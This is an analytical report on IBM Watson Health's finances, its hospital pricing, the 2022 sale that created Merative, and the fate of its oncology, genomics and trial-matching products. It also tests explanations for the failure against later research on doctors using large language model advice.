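IBM never disclosed what the Jeopardy! project cost. Eric Nyberg, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had worked on it, estimated up to $100 million (Goldman 2011, *IBM readies Watson for post-Jeopardy life*). Richard Doherty of the Envisioneering Group, which consulted for IBM, estimated between $1 billion and $2 billion. He assumed that Watson took 5 to 10 percent of IBM's $6 billion annual research budget for three years, or $900 million to $1.8 billion (CNNMoney 2010).

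Nyberg's estimate is much more believable than Doherty's figures. IBM describes a team of more than two dozen people working for five years. If 25 people each cost $300,000 a year, a fairly generous assumption, the salaries come to $37.5 million. Doherty's figures would mean spending at least $12 million a year per team member, and computing would not explain the difference. The team's 5,500 experiments took about 11 million hours of processor time, which the 2,880-core machine that played the match could have supplied in a little over five months.

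IBM gave the Watson Group a budget of more than $1 billion in 2014, including $100 million to invest in young companies building on the technology, and planned a staff of 2,000 for the division (Insurance Journal, 2014). IBM said it would spend the money over the next few years but did not say how many (BigDATAwire, 2014). The division sold to every industry, and IBM has not published how much of the budget went to medicine.

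Salaries were probably the largest cost. Watson Health had 7,000 employees in 2017, according to STAT's investigation in Scientific American, up from the roughly 5,000 IBM had expected after buying Truven. IBM did not publish the payroll. If salary and benefits averaged $100,000 per person, it would have been $700 million a year; at $150,000, it would have been just over $1 billion. At the lower figure, six years of salaries would have cost as much as all four companies.

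Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager who has written books on the company, thought IBM was spending too little. He told STAT that in the 1960s IBM had put about 11.5 times its annual earnings into developing its mainframe, equivalent to $137 billion for Watson. The comparison is hard to accept for medicine, because IBM did not yet know whether hospitals would want the product. Greulich himself thought IBM "ought to quit trying to cure cancer".

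### Why IBM thought it was worth the money

By mid-2017 IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row, and even the division built around Watson had started to decline. IBM estimated that health care was a $200 billion opportunity for Watson over the next several years, second to financial services at $300 billion. This was more realistic than the $7 trillion in world health spending that IBM had cited when it launched Watson Health, most of which pays for staff, buildings and drugs. But the estimate covered what customers might spend with any company, so investors could learn little from it about IBM's likely share.

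Watson had earned very little up to then. According to WUKY (2014), a public radio station, the Wall Street Journal reported that Watson had brought in $100 million over three years. According to the research firm ITIC, the same newspaper reported that IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, expected $10 billion a year within a decade, which would have required annual revenue to grow about 300-fold. Buying companies was the quickest way to add revenue, and in its chairman's letter to shareholders IBM (2016) presented the purchases as a source of expertise and data for Watson Health.

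IBM also had a good, more specific argument. American insurers and government programmes were starting to pay hospitals for results as well as for the number of treatments. A hospital that kept a diabetic patient from being readmitted lost the income from the second stay under the old system, but might earn a bonus under the new one, though only if it could show what happened to its patients and what their care cost. Hospitals and insurers would need software for that, and Truven, Phytel and Explorys sold it.

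Analysts saw some sense in the plan. John Osberg, a consultant on health-care mergers, noted that Truven had hospital and insurance clients that Watson Health lacked. Moore thought IBM could win over insurers that did not want to buy from Truven's main rival, Optum, because it belonged to the same group as a competing insurer. But Osberg expected trouble integrating four companies, and Moore wondered whether IBM could pull everything together "at a price point the market can afford".

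### What a hospital paid

Hospitals paid IBM a fee for each patient. DiSanzo told STAT that it ranged from $200 to $1,000, depending on how many Watson products the hospital bought. Some hospitals also paid for consulting, and linking the software to their electronic health records was expensive. STAT gave no typical price for either.

A hospital could avoid the cost of linking by typing in the cases, as the nurse at Jupiter Medical Center did for 90 minutes a week. Andrew Seidman of Memorial Sloan Kettering had estimated that each case took five to seven minutes. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is about $4 to $6 of a nurse's time per patient, a small fraction of the fee. But the nurse had to know what to enter, and a hospital without cancer specialists might have had nobody who did.

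Linking costs more per patient at small hospitals because the total is largely the same however many patients there are. Suppose a link costs $300,000 and lasts five years. A hospital with 2,000 cancer patients a year would pay $30 per patient for it. One with 200 would pay $300, which could more than double its cost per patient if it paid the lowest fee.

Whether the fee was worth paying depends on how often the advice changed doctors' decisions. In the Chinese study of 1,977 patients, doctors changed 5 percent of their decisions after seeing Watson's options. At $500 per patient, a hospital with similar doctors would pay $10,000 for each changed decision, and some of the changes would be for the worse. The non-specialists in the New Jersey study changed 39 percent of their decisions, which works out to about $1,300 per change. That could be excellent value if most of the changes were improvements,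 but the study didn't show that they were.

Watson might also have saved doctors time. S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India told STAT that his tumour board had 20 doctors and that for every case it discussed, there were five it could not get to. Software that reliably gave the board's answer could have covered those five. But the time saved is worth more where doctors earn more. If 20 doctors spend ten minutes on a case, they use a little over three hours in total. At $200 an hour that is worth about $670, more than a $500 fee, but at $50 an hour it is worth about $170, less than IBM's lowest price.

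### What the cancer product could earn

By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology. IBM did not publish how many patients they entered or what it earned from them, so the following figures are only an illustration. If 50 hospitals each used the software for 1,000 patients a year and paid $500 per patient, IBM would receive:

50 × 1,000 × $500 = $25 million a year

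The total would be $10 million at IBM's lowest fee and $50 million at its highest. At $25 million a year, IBM would have needed 160 years to recover $4 billion, even before its own costs. To earn a 10 percent annual return on the $4 billion from the cancer software alone, it would have needed $400 million a year in profit. Even if the entire fee were profit, that would require 800,000 patients a year, or 800 hospitals of this size.

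On the same assumptions, the 230 hospitals IBM counted in 2018, including users of its genomics products, would have brought in $115 million a year. A thousand patients per hospital is probably too high, though, since published studies from Gil Medical Center and Qingdao covered only tens or hundreds of patients.

This comparison shows how small the cancer product was, but it is unfair as a judgement on the $4 billion. IBM spent that money on companies with revenue of their own, not on Watson for Oncology. Truven and Merge alone had combined annual sales of about $823 million before they joined IBM, some 33 times the figure in the illustration.

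### The hospitals that needed it most

Watson for Oncology had the most to offer hospitals without cancer specialists, but those hospitals were the least able to pay for it. Bumrungrad, the private hospital in Bangkok, could afford the software, but its oncologists did not need it to recommend what they already did. UB Songdo, the hospital in the Mongolian capital that followed the advice nearly 100 percent of the time, had no oncologists. Without the software, general doctors with little or no cancer training would have chosen its patients' treatment.

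Nan Chen, who ran the Bangkok program, told STAT that Mongolia was "the kind of thing that IBM is dreaming about". The Mongolian hospital, UB Songdo, is a limited precedent because Chen's company was its majority owner. The company had money and expertise, and it supplied a version that specialists in Bangkok had already adapted. A similar independent hospital would have had to find the money and expertise itself. Still, advice from New York was quite likely better than having no specialist at all.

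Rometty made the same case on a larger scale in a 2017 interview with Harvard Business Review, quoted in Global Relay's *Private equity investment gives Watson Health data a new lease of life*. She said that parts of China and India had one oncologist for perhaps 1,600 patients and that Watson could bring them world-class care. The need was real, but a fee of several hundred dollars is a large expense for a hospital that can't afford to hire specialists, and the advice was useful only if patients could also afford the drugs it recommended. In the Korean and Chinese studies, some patients could not, even at large city hospitals.

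In the United States, where hospitals could more easily pay, only two had adopted the product when STAT investigated. At Jupiter, the software recommended the chemotherapy that doctors had already chosen for a 73-year-old lung-cancer patient. One of the doctors, Sujal Shah, found the attached articles reassuring but said the program had not told him anything new.

Some well-staffed hospitals bought Watson for other reasons. Gil Medical Center in South Korea showed Watson's treatment options on a large screen in a room where patients met five doctors, and gave patients a printed packet of treatments and articles to take home. Uhn Lee, who ran the program there, said junior doctors could use the data on the screen to challenge their seniors. These may be real benefits, but a hospital could get most of them from a good guideline and a search of the journals.

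Governments or charities could have paid for Watson at hospitals that could not afford it. The health ministry of a country with few oncologists might have bought access for the whole country and spread the cost of adapting it. None of the customers STAT described had this kind of arrangement, and IBM charged per patient, which suited hospitals with large budgets.

### The Jefferies report

In July 2017 James Kisner and two other analysts at the investment bank Jefferies published a critical report on Watson as a whole. They kept their "underperform" rating on IBM's shares and cut their price target from $135 to $125, according to WRAL TechWire's *Big trouble ahead for IBM?* (2017). They thought Watson was one of the more mature AI platforms on sale. According to Feldman's *Financial Analyst Takes Critical Look at IBM Watson* (2017), their main objection was that customers needed expensive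 consulting from IBM to use Watson, which would limit how many bought it.

Software companies usually make money because later customers cost far less to serve than the first. If each new customer needs months of consultants' time, that advantage mostly disappears, and customers pay much more than the advertised price. IBM's health business fits this description. MD Anderson had spent $62 million, nearly all of it on IBM and another consulting firm, and any hospital with its own drugs and guidelines might need more custom work.

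The analysts also argued that IBM was losing the competition for AI specialists, partly on the grounds that Amazon had ten times as many job listings. Job listings are weaker evidence, since companies advertise in different ways and a count of listings does not show who gets hired. In response, IBM told STAT that it had more than 5,000 open positions in the United States.

SiliconANGLE's *Wall Street analyst says IBM Watson is ‘outgunned’ in AI battle* (2017), citing the same analysis, reported that IBM had invested more than $20 billion in Watson. All the companies IBM bought between 2014 and 2016, in every field, cost about $10 billion, so the $20 billion must include a great deal of spending outside the medical business, probably across IBM's whole data and analytics business.

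### Revenue and losses

IBM did not publish separate results for Watson Health. The health-data business was part of its Software segment until early 2022, when IBM moved it to a category for businesses it was selling. The best figures come from unnamed sources who spoke to journalists in early 2021. Grant and Giles (2021), in *IBM Is Said to Consider Sale of Watson Health Amid Cloud Focus*, reported that the unit had revenue of about $1 billion a year and was not profitable. SiliconANGLE's *IBM reportedly mulling spinoff of $1B Watson Health unit* (2021) said the Wall Street Journal's sources reported the same. AuntMinnie's *IBM again considering sale of Watson Health* (2022) reported that the unit was still losing money when IBM looked for buyers again at the end of 2021. Nobody has published the size of the losses.

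The billion dollars probably came almost entirely from the companies IBM had bought. Truven and Merge together would have reached it by growing about 4 percent a year from their last results as independent companies, without any revenue from Explorys, Phytel, Watson for Oncology or Cúram, a maker of social services software that IBM had bought in 2011 and later moved into the unit. Either the purchased companies had shrunk or IBM's own products earned very little, and quite possibly both.

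Doug Meil, who worked at Explorys, one of the companies IBM acquired, wrote in Communications of the ACM's *What Happened to Watson Health?* that most of Watson Health's products and customers at its formation came from acquisitions. Explorys customers began to end their contracts in 2017, and many more did so in 2018. That May, IBM laid off staff across Watson Health, with especially deep cuts at the acquired companies.

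Watson Health may have been "not profitable" partly because of accounting. A company that buys another spreads the cost of the acquired software and customer relationships over several years as an expense. For Truven and Merge this came to nearly $180 million a year, which could turn a modest operating profit into a loss if IBM charged it to the unit. Payroll could also explain a loss. Had Watson Health still employed 7,000 people in 2021, salaries of $100,000 each would have taken 70 percent of its revenue, before computers, offices or sales. IBM had paid more than four times annual revenue for Truven and Merge, and in 2022 it sold most of Watson Health, reportedly for close to one year's revenue.

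## The 2022 sale and the fate of each product

IBM received $1.065 billion in 2022 for most of Watson Health. The buyer got databases and software that IBM had acquired from other companies. By then IBM had dropped the cancer and drug-discovery products that had made the Watson name famous in medicine.

### Two attempts to sell

IBM first looked for a buyer for Watson Health in early 2021, with Morgan Stanley running the process, but reached no deal. That July, Lohr (2021) wrote in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* that IBM had settled on a humbler vision for the technology. Around the turn of the year IBM tried again, hoping for more than $1 billion, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *IBM Tries To Sell Watson Health Again*.

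IBM's second attempt to sell Watson Health succeeded. On 21 January 2022, IBM and the private equity firm Francisco Partners announced a signed agreement. They did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources put it above $1 billion. IBM's *2022 Annual Report*, published the following year, gave the exact figure as $1,065 million. IBM received all of it in cash on 30 June 2022, when the sale closed in the United States and Canada. The sale closed in most other countries in the second half of the year, and IBM expected to finish the rest by mid-2023. IBM also agreed to run computer systems and other services for the buyer during the handover.

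The deal did not include IBM's core Watson technology (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*).

### What Francisco Partners bought

The announcement by Francisco Partners (2022) listed six groups of products.

| Asset | What it does | How IBM came to own it |
|---|---|---|
| Health Insights | Analyses claims so that employers and insurers can see what their members' care costs | Truven |
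| MarketScan | Supplies insurance-claims data for medical research | Truven |
| Micromedex | Gives doctors and pharmacists reference information on drugs | Truven |
| Clinical Development | Manages the data from clinical trials | Merge |
| Social Program Management | Runs benefits systems for governments | Cúram, bought in 2011 |
| Imaging software | Stores and displays medical scans | Merge |

The sale also included Phytel's software for following up patients, which the buyer grouped with Social Program Management. Explorys is missing from the list of products. Doug Meil wrote in Communications of the ACM that Explorys customers had left as they realised IBM would never deliver the plans its managers had presented.

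None of these products descends from DeepQA, the system that won Jeopardy!, and the sale did not include that technology. All six lines of business existed before IBM bought the companies that ran them. The closest connection was probably in Micromedex, to which IBM had added a Watson-branded tool that let users type questions about drugs. That tool belonged to a later family of Watson products for building chatbots.

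### How IBM recorded a gain

IBM reported a pre-tax gain of $258 million on the sale, although the business had cost more than $4 billion to assemble. The gain is measured against the value of the assets in IBM's accounts at the time of sale. The selling price was $1,065 million, so the assets' book value was roughly $807 million, including any selling costs.

The goodwill from Truven and Merge alone had come to about $2.6 billion. Under American accounting rules, companies do not write goodwill down year by year. A company can pool it in a large division, and when it sells part of that division, the goodwill it removes depends on what that part is worth at the time of the sale, not on what the company originally paid. A disappointing purchase can therefore go years without producing a visible loss if it is part of a healthy software division. This is probably what happened here, so the $258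 million is not evidence that IBM made money on Watson Health.

The same annual report contains the best official evidence of how the business was doing. IBM moved the health assets into a category called "Other–divested businesses" before the sale and restated the earlier years to match.

| Other–divested businesses, $ millions | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 904 | 785 | 318 |
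| Pre-tax result | −70 | −102 | 91 |

The 2022 result includes the gain. Without it, the category lost $167 million. The category also includes other businesses that IBM had sold, so its 2021 revenue of $785 million is best read as an upper limit for the health assets. That is less than the billion dollars that journalists' sources gave for Watson Health early that year, but the sources may have been counting products that were not in the sale.

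IBM lists the yearly cost of writing off acquired software and customer relationships on a separate line, so the losses in the table do not appear to include it. This makes it less likely that the unit was unprofitable mainly because of accounting. Revenue also fell 13 percent between 2020 and 2021.

Francisco Partners paid at least 1.4 times the business's 2021 revenue. Global Relay quoted a TechCrunch reporter who wondered why IBM was leaving health care "for such a low price" when Oracle had just agreed to pay $28 billion for Cerner, which sells electronic health records. Cerner had annual sales of $5 billion to $6 billion, so Oracle paid roughly five times revenue. Microsoft had agreed in 2021 to pay nearly $20 billion for Nuance, the speech-recognition company that had been IBM's first partner in medicine ten years earlier. Buyers were willing to pay a lot for health-care software at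 the time, but much less for IBM's shrinking, loss-making collection of it.

### Why the loss is only a rough figure

IBM paid between $4.0 billion and about $4.4 billion for the four health-data companies. Subtracting the sale price gives a loss of $2.9 billion to $3.3 billion, but this calculation leaves out a good deal. Goldman's (2025) less specific statement in *Inside IBM's rebound* that IBM "lost billions" is safe enough.

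The biggest omission is what the companies earned or lost while IBM owned them. Before IBM bought them, Truven and Merge together earned about $156 million a year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. If they had kept that up for six years, IBM would have collected about $0.9 billion, and the loss would shrink to $2.0–2.4 billion. If the unit instead lost $100 million a year, the loss would grow to $3.5–3.9 billion. The published figures for 2020 and 2021 look more like the second case, but IBM has released nothing comparable for the earlier years.

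The purchase and sale prices also cover different assets. The $1,065 million included Cúram's software, although Cúram was not one of the four companies, so excluding it would make the loss on those four larger. Counting what IBM kept would make the loss smaller, since IBM retained whatever it had learned or built that was not on the list of assets sold, including the core Watson technology. The value of what it kept is hard to estimate, and it may not have been worth much for medicine.

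### The products IBM had already dropped

**Watson for Drug Discovery** was the first product to end, when IBM stopped selling it in April 2019. It searched scientific papers for links between genes, proteins and diseases to suggest targets for researchers to test. Its best-known result concerns amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. In *Artificial intelligence in neurodegenerative disease research* (2018), Bakkar and colleagues at the Barrow Neurological Institute in Arizona worked with IBM researchers to find more proteins involved in ALS. Watson ranked proteins that bind to RNA by how closely the literature on them resembled the literature on proteins already known to be involved. The team then examined the ten highest-ranked proteins in the laboratory and in patients' tissue. Eight showed links to the disease, and five of those links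 were new.

That is a good result, and one of the few in which someone tested Watson's medical suggestions by experiment instead of comparing them with doctors' judgments. But a protein's abnormal behavior in ALS may be a consequence of the disease and not a cause, and even if it is a cause, developing a drug takes many years. Pharmaceutical companies had to pay for the tool long before they could know whether it had helped them.

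IBM discontinued Watson for Oncology and Watson for Genomics around 2020. In the Thai study, still the best test of Watson for Oncology, a panel rejected the software's treatment choices more often than the doctors'.

Watson for Genomics had the narrower job of looking up the mutations in a patient's tumour in databases and journals that change every week. A laboratory reads part of the tumour's DNA and returns a list of mutations, many of which do nothing. Each one has to be looked up to work out whether it drives the cancer and whether a drug or a clinical trial targets it.

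In *Evaluating Clinical Genome Sequence Analysis by Watson for Genomics* (2018), Itahashi and colleagues gave the software results from 198 patients at a Japanese cancer hospital whose tumours specialists had already analysed. The software and the specialists classified 705 of the 785 mutations (89.8 percent) the same way, as harmful, harmless or of unknown significance. Their classifications also matched for 39 of 40 amplifications, where a tumour has extra copies of a gene, but for only 17 of 22 fusions, where two genes have joined. With a newer version about a year later, agreement on mutations rose to 94.5 percent.

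For the alterations that both the specialists and the software classified as harmful, the specialists had proposed 104 targeted therapies. The software found 88 of these and suggested 225 others. The researchers did not establish how many of the 225 would have helped patients. Some may have been drugs the specialists had considered and rejected, or trials the patients could not join.

A larger American study helps explain where the extra options came from. Patel and colleagues, in *Enhancing Next-Generation Sequencing-Guided Cancer Care Through Cognitive Computing* (2018), ran the software on 1,018 patients at the University of North Carolina. In 323 of them (32 percent), it found possibly important mutations that the hospital's experts had not flagged, and it took less than three minutes per case. Most of these mutations mattered because they could qualify a patient for a clinical trial.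 For nearly a quarter of the 323 patients, the relevant trial had opened within the previous month. The experts had not been careless in these cases, because they had reviewed them before the trials opened. A program can easily recheck cases every week.

This was probably the best use of Watson in medicine. The question had a published, factual answer, the kind the quiz system had been good at finding, and a specialist could check each suggestion quickly. But the market was small, and neither study measured whether patients lived longer.

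**Watson for Clinical Trial Matching** compared patients' records with the entry rules of trials, such as the stage of a cancer or the drugs a patient had already taken. It is less clear when IBM stopped selling the product, but it was not among the assets named in the 2022 sale. At Highlands Oncology Group, a practice in Arkansas, a coordinator took 110 minutes to screen 90 patients for three breast-cancer trials by hand and 24 minutes with the software. That saves about one minute per patient, which adds up in a busy clinic but is useful only if the software does not exclude eligible patients.

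IBM reported in 2018 that enrolment in trials of drug treatments for breast cancer at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had risen from an average of 3.5 patients a month to 6.3 after the clinic introduced the software. That is about 63 patients in the 18 months before and about 69 in the 11 months after. The rise is too large to be explained by chance. But Mayo had brought in a team of coordinators to screen patients at the same time, and they could have raised enrolment without any software. A fair test would have compared two clinics that both had coordinators, only one of which used the software.

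### IBM's explanation

IBM's official reason for the sale was to focus on cloud computing and AI. Tom Rosamilia, who ran IBM's software business, called it "a clear next step" towards that goal, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *IBM sells off part of Watson Health* (2022). Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told TechCrunch that IBM was getting rid of businesses that took up attention, took up capital and risked damaging its reputation, and that Watson Health did all three.

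Arvind Krishna became IBM's chief executive in April 2020. In a 2021 television interview with Axios on HBO, he said that health care would always be more subtle and more heavily regulated than other fields, because a decision might mean life or death for somebody. "So in healthcare, it turns out maybe we were too optimistic," he said.

His account has changed since then. In 2022 he told a conference that IBM had sold the business because it lacked expertise in the sector, WRAL TechWire reported, and that the sale had nothing to do with its commitment to AI. In TIME's *IBM Was Once King of AI*, an interview from the same year, he was "completely unapologetic" about the decade as a whole. He argued that the market had not been ready to trust AI in critical work and that IBM should have begun where mistakes matter little, such as film recommendations on a website. By 2025 he was attributing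 more of the problem to IBM, telling Goldman that the gaps between its technology and the problem it had chosen "were just way too big".

He gave his fullest account in June 2026, in Masters of Scale's *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*. He listed three mistakes: IBM had built one large application for a single industry instead of components that customers could assemble, it had picked perhaps the hardest industry of all, and it knew nothing about the customer. He said that no IBM employees sell to doctors or deal with the FDA.

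The last point is an exaggeration. Truven and Merge both sold to hospitals, so buying them gave IBM many employees who knew those customers. The point is closer to the truth for Watson for Oncology, because IBM had to win over cancer doctors one hospital at a time.

### Merative

Francisco Partners launched the business as Merative on the day the sale closed. The investment firms True Wind Capital and Sixth Street joined Francisco Partners, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Merative new name for IBM's Watson Health data resources*. Merative is based in Ann Arbor, Michigan, as Truven had been. According to the January announcement, the existing managers would stay in similar roles, but the new owners appointed Gerry McCarthy as chief executive, and Paul Roma, who had run Watson Health, became an adviser to Francisco Partners.

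Axios' *Merative enters next era* (2023) called the company a "hodgepodge" of health technology and reported that its owners might sell parts of it. Merative has since moved towards treating its products as separate brands, several of them under the names they had before IBM. In December 2026 Merative was promoting four:

- Merge, for medical images
- Micromedex, for drug information
- Truven, for claims data and analysis
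- Zelta, for managing clinical trials

In June, the company was still publicising the part that Cúram, the benefits software, played in building Scotland's new social security system.

The businesses IBM bought seem to be doing fairly well. Merge's software for monitoring blood flow during heart procedures has topped the customer rankings of the research firm KLAS for 14 years running, and Micromedex came first among drug references in 2026. Truven has bought Springbuk, a company that analyses health data for employers. Morgan Health, the health-care arm of the bank JPMorgan Chase, has invested in Merative, with Truven particularly in mind. But Merative is private and publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether it earns a good return on the $1,065 million.

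AI has also returned to these products. Micromedex now has an AI search tool, and the AI search company Perplexity has chosen Micromedex as a source of drug information. In September 2026, Truven launched an AI tool that helps researchers judge within minutes whether its MarketScan data suit a study (Truven, 2026). MarketScan now covers 95 million people with active insurance and has covered more than 300 million over its history.

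In these products, the AI helps customers find information in databases they already pay for. This task is less ambitious than advising on cancer treatment, and the results are much easier to check.

### What watsonx is

IBM kept the Watson name and now uses it for watsonx, which it launched in 2023 and described in that year's annual report as its flagship platform for AI and data. Companies use it to build and run AI models for tasks such as answering customers' questions, modernising old code and automating office work.

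The underlying technology differs from DeepQA, which relied on dozens of hand-written scorers. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text and can be adapted to many tasks. IBM's researchers briefed Krishna on these models in November 2021, two months before the sale of Watson Health, and he then directed billions of dollars of research money towards them. The approach fits his preference for building blocks over a single grand application well, though the later technology may also have shaped the lesson he draws from Watson.

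IBM put its generative AI business at more than $12.5 billion in total from 2023 to the end of 2025. That total is not for watsonx sales alone. Goldman reported that most of the business IBM added in early 2025 was consulting, which can include setting up other companies' models. Krishna said in June 2026 that IBM does not see itself as a supplier of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products build on. He expects them to become interchangeable and wants IBM to help companies choose the cheapest one that meets their needs.

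Goldman named financial services, supply chains and IT operations as the fields in which IBM was concentrating watsonx. Health care was not among them.

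## Why Watson Health failed: the explanations tested

People who built Watson, bought it or reported on it have offered five main explanations for its failure in medicine. Each implies something about how other medical AI should fare, so each can be checked against the many products hospitals have tried since 2022. The comparison is rough because these products differ from Watson in several ways at once, but it can rule out more explanations than Watson's history alone.

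### The five explanations

Ari Caroline, who worked on the IBM project at Memorial Sloan Kettering until 2014, thinks the technology was too weak. In the Aventine podcast episode *How IBM's Big Bet Failed*, he recalled that the software was "often, frequently wrong" and made recommendations even when it lacked the information to do so. IBM corrected individual errors but did not change the underlying system. Shane Greenstein, a business professor, said IBM had chosen "the highest bar possible" for "an immature technology", according to Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021). Ferrucci had warned colleagues in 2011 that Watson was not ready to answer just any question a business might ask.

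Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, blames the data as well as inflated expectations. He told Aventine that finding and cleaning data is 80 percent of the work in machine learning and that IBM did it badly. To show how records mislead software that uses only a test result, he described white men aged 50 to 65 with a low white blood cell count. Fewer than 3 percent of those who have blood drawn at three in the afternoon die within three years, compared with 53 percent of those who have it drawn at three in the morning, because men tested at that hour are already in hospital and very ill.

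Other versions of the data explanation concern Watson's training data. Brookings' *The opportunities and challenges of data analytics in health care* traced Watson's unsafe advice to the invented cases used to train it. MIT Technology Review's *A reality check for IBM’s AI ambitions* (2017) described a deeper gap, which is that hospitals have no information to give a machine about how patients get on at home. Paul Tang, a physician who worked for Watson Health, asked his wife's surgeon when she would be back to normal after a knee replacement, and realised that the surgeon didn't know, because most doctors never learn how their patients do after they leave.

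A third group thinks IBM sold the product before it had evidence. John Frownfelter, a physician at a company that sells clinical AI, argued in *Why IBM Watson Health could never live up to the promises* (MedCity News, 2021) that IBM had put marketing before results. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, told STAT that a company should have to prove that such software is safe and effective before selling it. Martin Kohn, the IBM doctor whose slides explained the early medical system, recalled recommending small "credibility demonstrations", such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, and being told he didn't understand.

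The financial explanation is that a hospital gains little from better advice. Radiology Business' *AI adoption is lagging in radiology and the rest of healthcare* describes research by Goldfarb and Teodoridis for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. They found that hospitals asked for AI skills less often in clinical jobs than in administrative or research ones, and attributed this to misaligned incentives, mistrust, regulation and poor data. IBM had some experience of the incentive problem. According to a STAT report summarised by Healthcare Dive, its executives told staff in June 2018 that they were cutting back the hospital business because of weak demand for tools that manage pay-for-performance contracts.

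Watson's defenders think that the idea was sound but early and that the press treated it unfairly. Selanikio wrote in *The Shaming of Watson* that it was a miracle of technology that a computer could usually pick the same treatment as a highly trained oncologist. He conceded that IBM had hyped the product and that it needed more validation. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson program at Gil Medical Center, told STAT that AI was coming to every field of medicine anyway, so "why don't we just start early?"

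| Explanation | What to expect after 2022 if it is right |
|---|---|
| The technology was too weak | Stronger models give better advice, and doctors who use them decide better |
| Usable data were missing | Stronger models still disappoint where records are scattered or incomplete |
| IBM sold before it had evidence | Tested products spread, and hospitals drop untested ones |
| Hospitals had no reason to pay | Tools that save staff time or raise income sell, while tools that only improve decisions do not |
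| The idea was sound but early | Watson's idea returns and works |

### How much stronger the technology is

WatsonPaths answered 48 percent of its exam questions correctly. The best language models now match or exceed trained physicians on the board examinations for kidney specialists, according to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a model that cited its sources answered about 87 percent of 2,207 dermatology questions correctly. The gap in scores is very large, though it is not an exact measure of progress because the exams differ.

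Language software has also become better at reading medical records. Strickland (2019) reported in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said such software was "still incredibly worse than humans" and missed ambiguity and subtle clues in medical documents. That was a reasonable judgement then. By 2025, language models in Flatiron's study were extracting facts about cancer progression from records about as accurately as trained readers.

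In 2021 the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence compared language software from IBM, Amazon, Google and Microsoft on standard tasks such as identifying people and places. IBM's did as well as its rivals' and sometimes better. The test came too late to show how Watson compared in 2015, but it suggests that the whole industry lacked the tools for the job IBM had taken on.

How good an adviser needs to be depends on the person it advises. Suppose a doctor would be right in a share d of cases without help, the software is right in a share m, and the doctor always follows it. The share of right decisions then changes by:

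change = m − d

In the Thai study, always following Watson would have lowered the share of acceptable treatments by 9 percentage points. If a doctor were right 70 percent of the time and a model 87 percent, always following the model would raise the share by 17 points.

These results strongly support the view that Watson's technology was too weak. They also support the claim that IBM was early, since a later system can do what Watson was supposed to do.

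### Whether data were the obstacle

Newer general-purpose language models weaken one version of the explanation that Watson Health failed for lack of data. Lynda Chin called the shortage of patient records a showstopper for the MD Anderson project, and IBM paid billions for companies that held such records. But the newer models acquired most of their medical knowledge from text, without a worldwide pool of patients' outcomes. Researchers still need such a pool to discover which treatments work best in small groups of patients.

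IBM's purchases also count against the idea that more records would have saved Watson Health. Explorys arguably held the largest store of clinical data in the United States, but it lost its customers within about three years of joining IBM. Doug Meil, who worked there, blamed management in Communications of the ACM. IBM pressed the companies it had bought to replace their software with IBM's own, which sometimes used older technology. Explorys moved to IBM's version of Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large data sets, and IBM then discontinued it. While managers planned to rebuild every product on IBM's cloud, they neglected the versions customers were using.

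The explanation is much stronger for the record of the patient being treated. Even a model with complete knowledge of oncology can't recommend a drug safely without a record of which drugs the patient has already had. Caroline pointed out that hospitals had designed the coded fields for billing, so the result doctors most want for a breast cancer, whether the tumour is HER2-positive, was often only in free text.

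Scattered records are still a problem. When Google launched a health-care version of its Gemini AI in November 2026, John D'Angelo, chief executive of the hospital group Northwell, said that scattered records led to repeat scans and wasted spending (Gioino, 2026, *Google launches Gemini for healthcare*). Bilal Muhsin of the medical technology company BD called the quality and timeliness of data the biggest problem in medicine (Kayser, 2026, *AI Chief*). Google and BD have a reason to stress this problem because they sell products meant to solve it. D'Angelo has no such reason, since he was complaining about his own hospitals' records.

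### What happens when doctors get the advice

A strong model doesn't necessarily make a doctor better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises two randomised trials of GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. In one, doctors who could use GPT-4 reasoned no better about written cases than doctors with conventional resources, although the model did well by itself. In the other, doctors received information about a case in stages, and GPT-4 led to a modest improvement.

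*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment in radiology, varied the format of a model's advice. Doctors who saw the model's ordinary answer were right 5.0 percentage points more often than doctors without it (margin of error −1.8 to 11.8). Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were right 2.5 points more often (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither gain is distinguishable from zero, but the researchers found that the format mattered a great deal. Watson for Oncology also presented a list of options, which was of little use to a doctor who already knew the likely answers.

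The least experienced people gained the most. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 34 students worked through cases with a language model and 34 without. Students with the model named the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85 percent of the students with the model made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did.

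IBM had also argued that Watson would help most where specialists were scarce. IBM's New Jersey study seemed to show this, but it scored doctors against Watson's own list. The rheumatology trial is much better evidence because it scored answers against an independent correct answer. However, it tested students on written cases, and a practising doctor in a hospital without specialists knows more than a student and sees messier cases.

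Doctors can also trust a good model too much. In the dermatology study, 46 physicians answered 16 questions each without being told that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. Their accuracy improved, but they also relied on some of the wrong answers.

Following a model can make a doctor more accurate overall and still cause new errors that harm some patients. The doctor in the earlier example is right on 70 of 100 questions alone and always follows a model that is right on 87. If their mistakes are unrelated, the doctor gains about 26 right answers and loses about 9 that the doctor would have gotten right alone.

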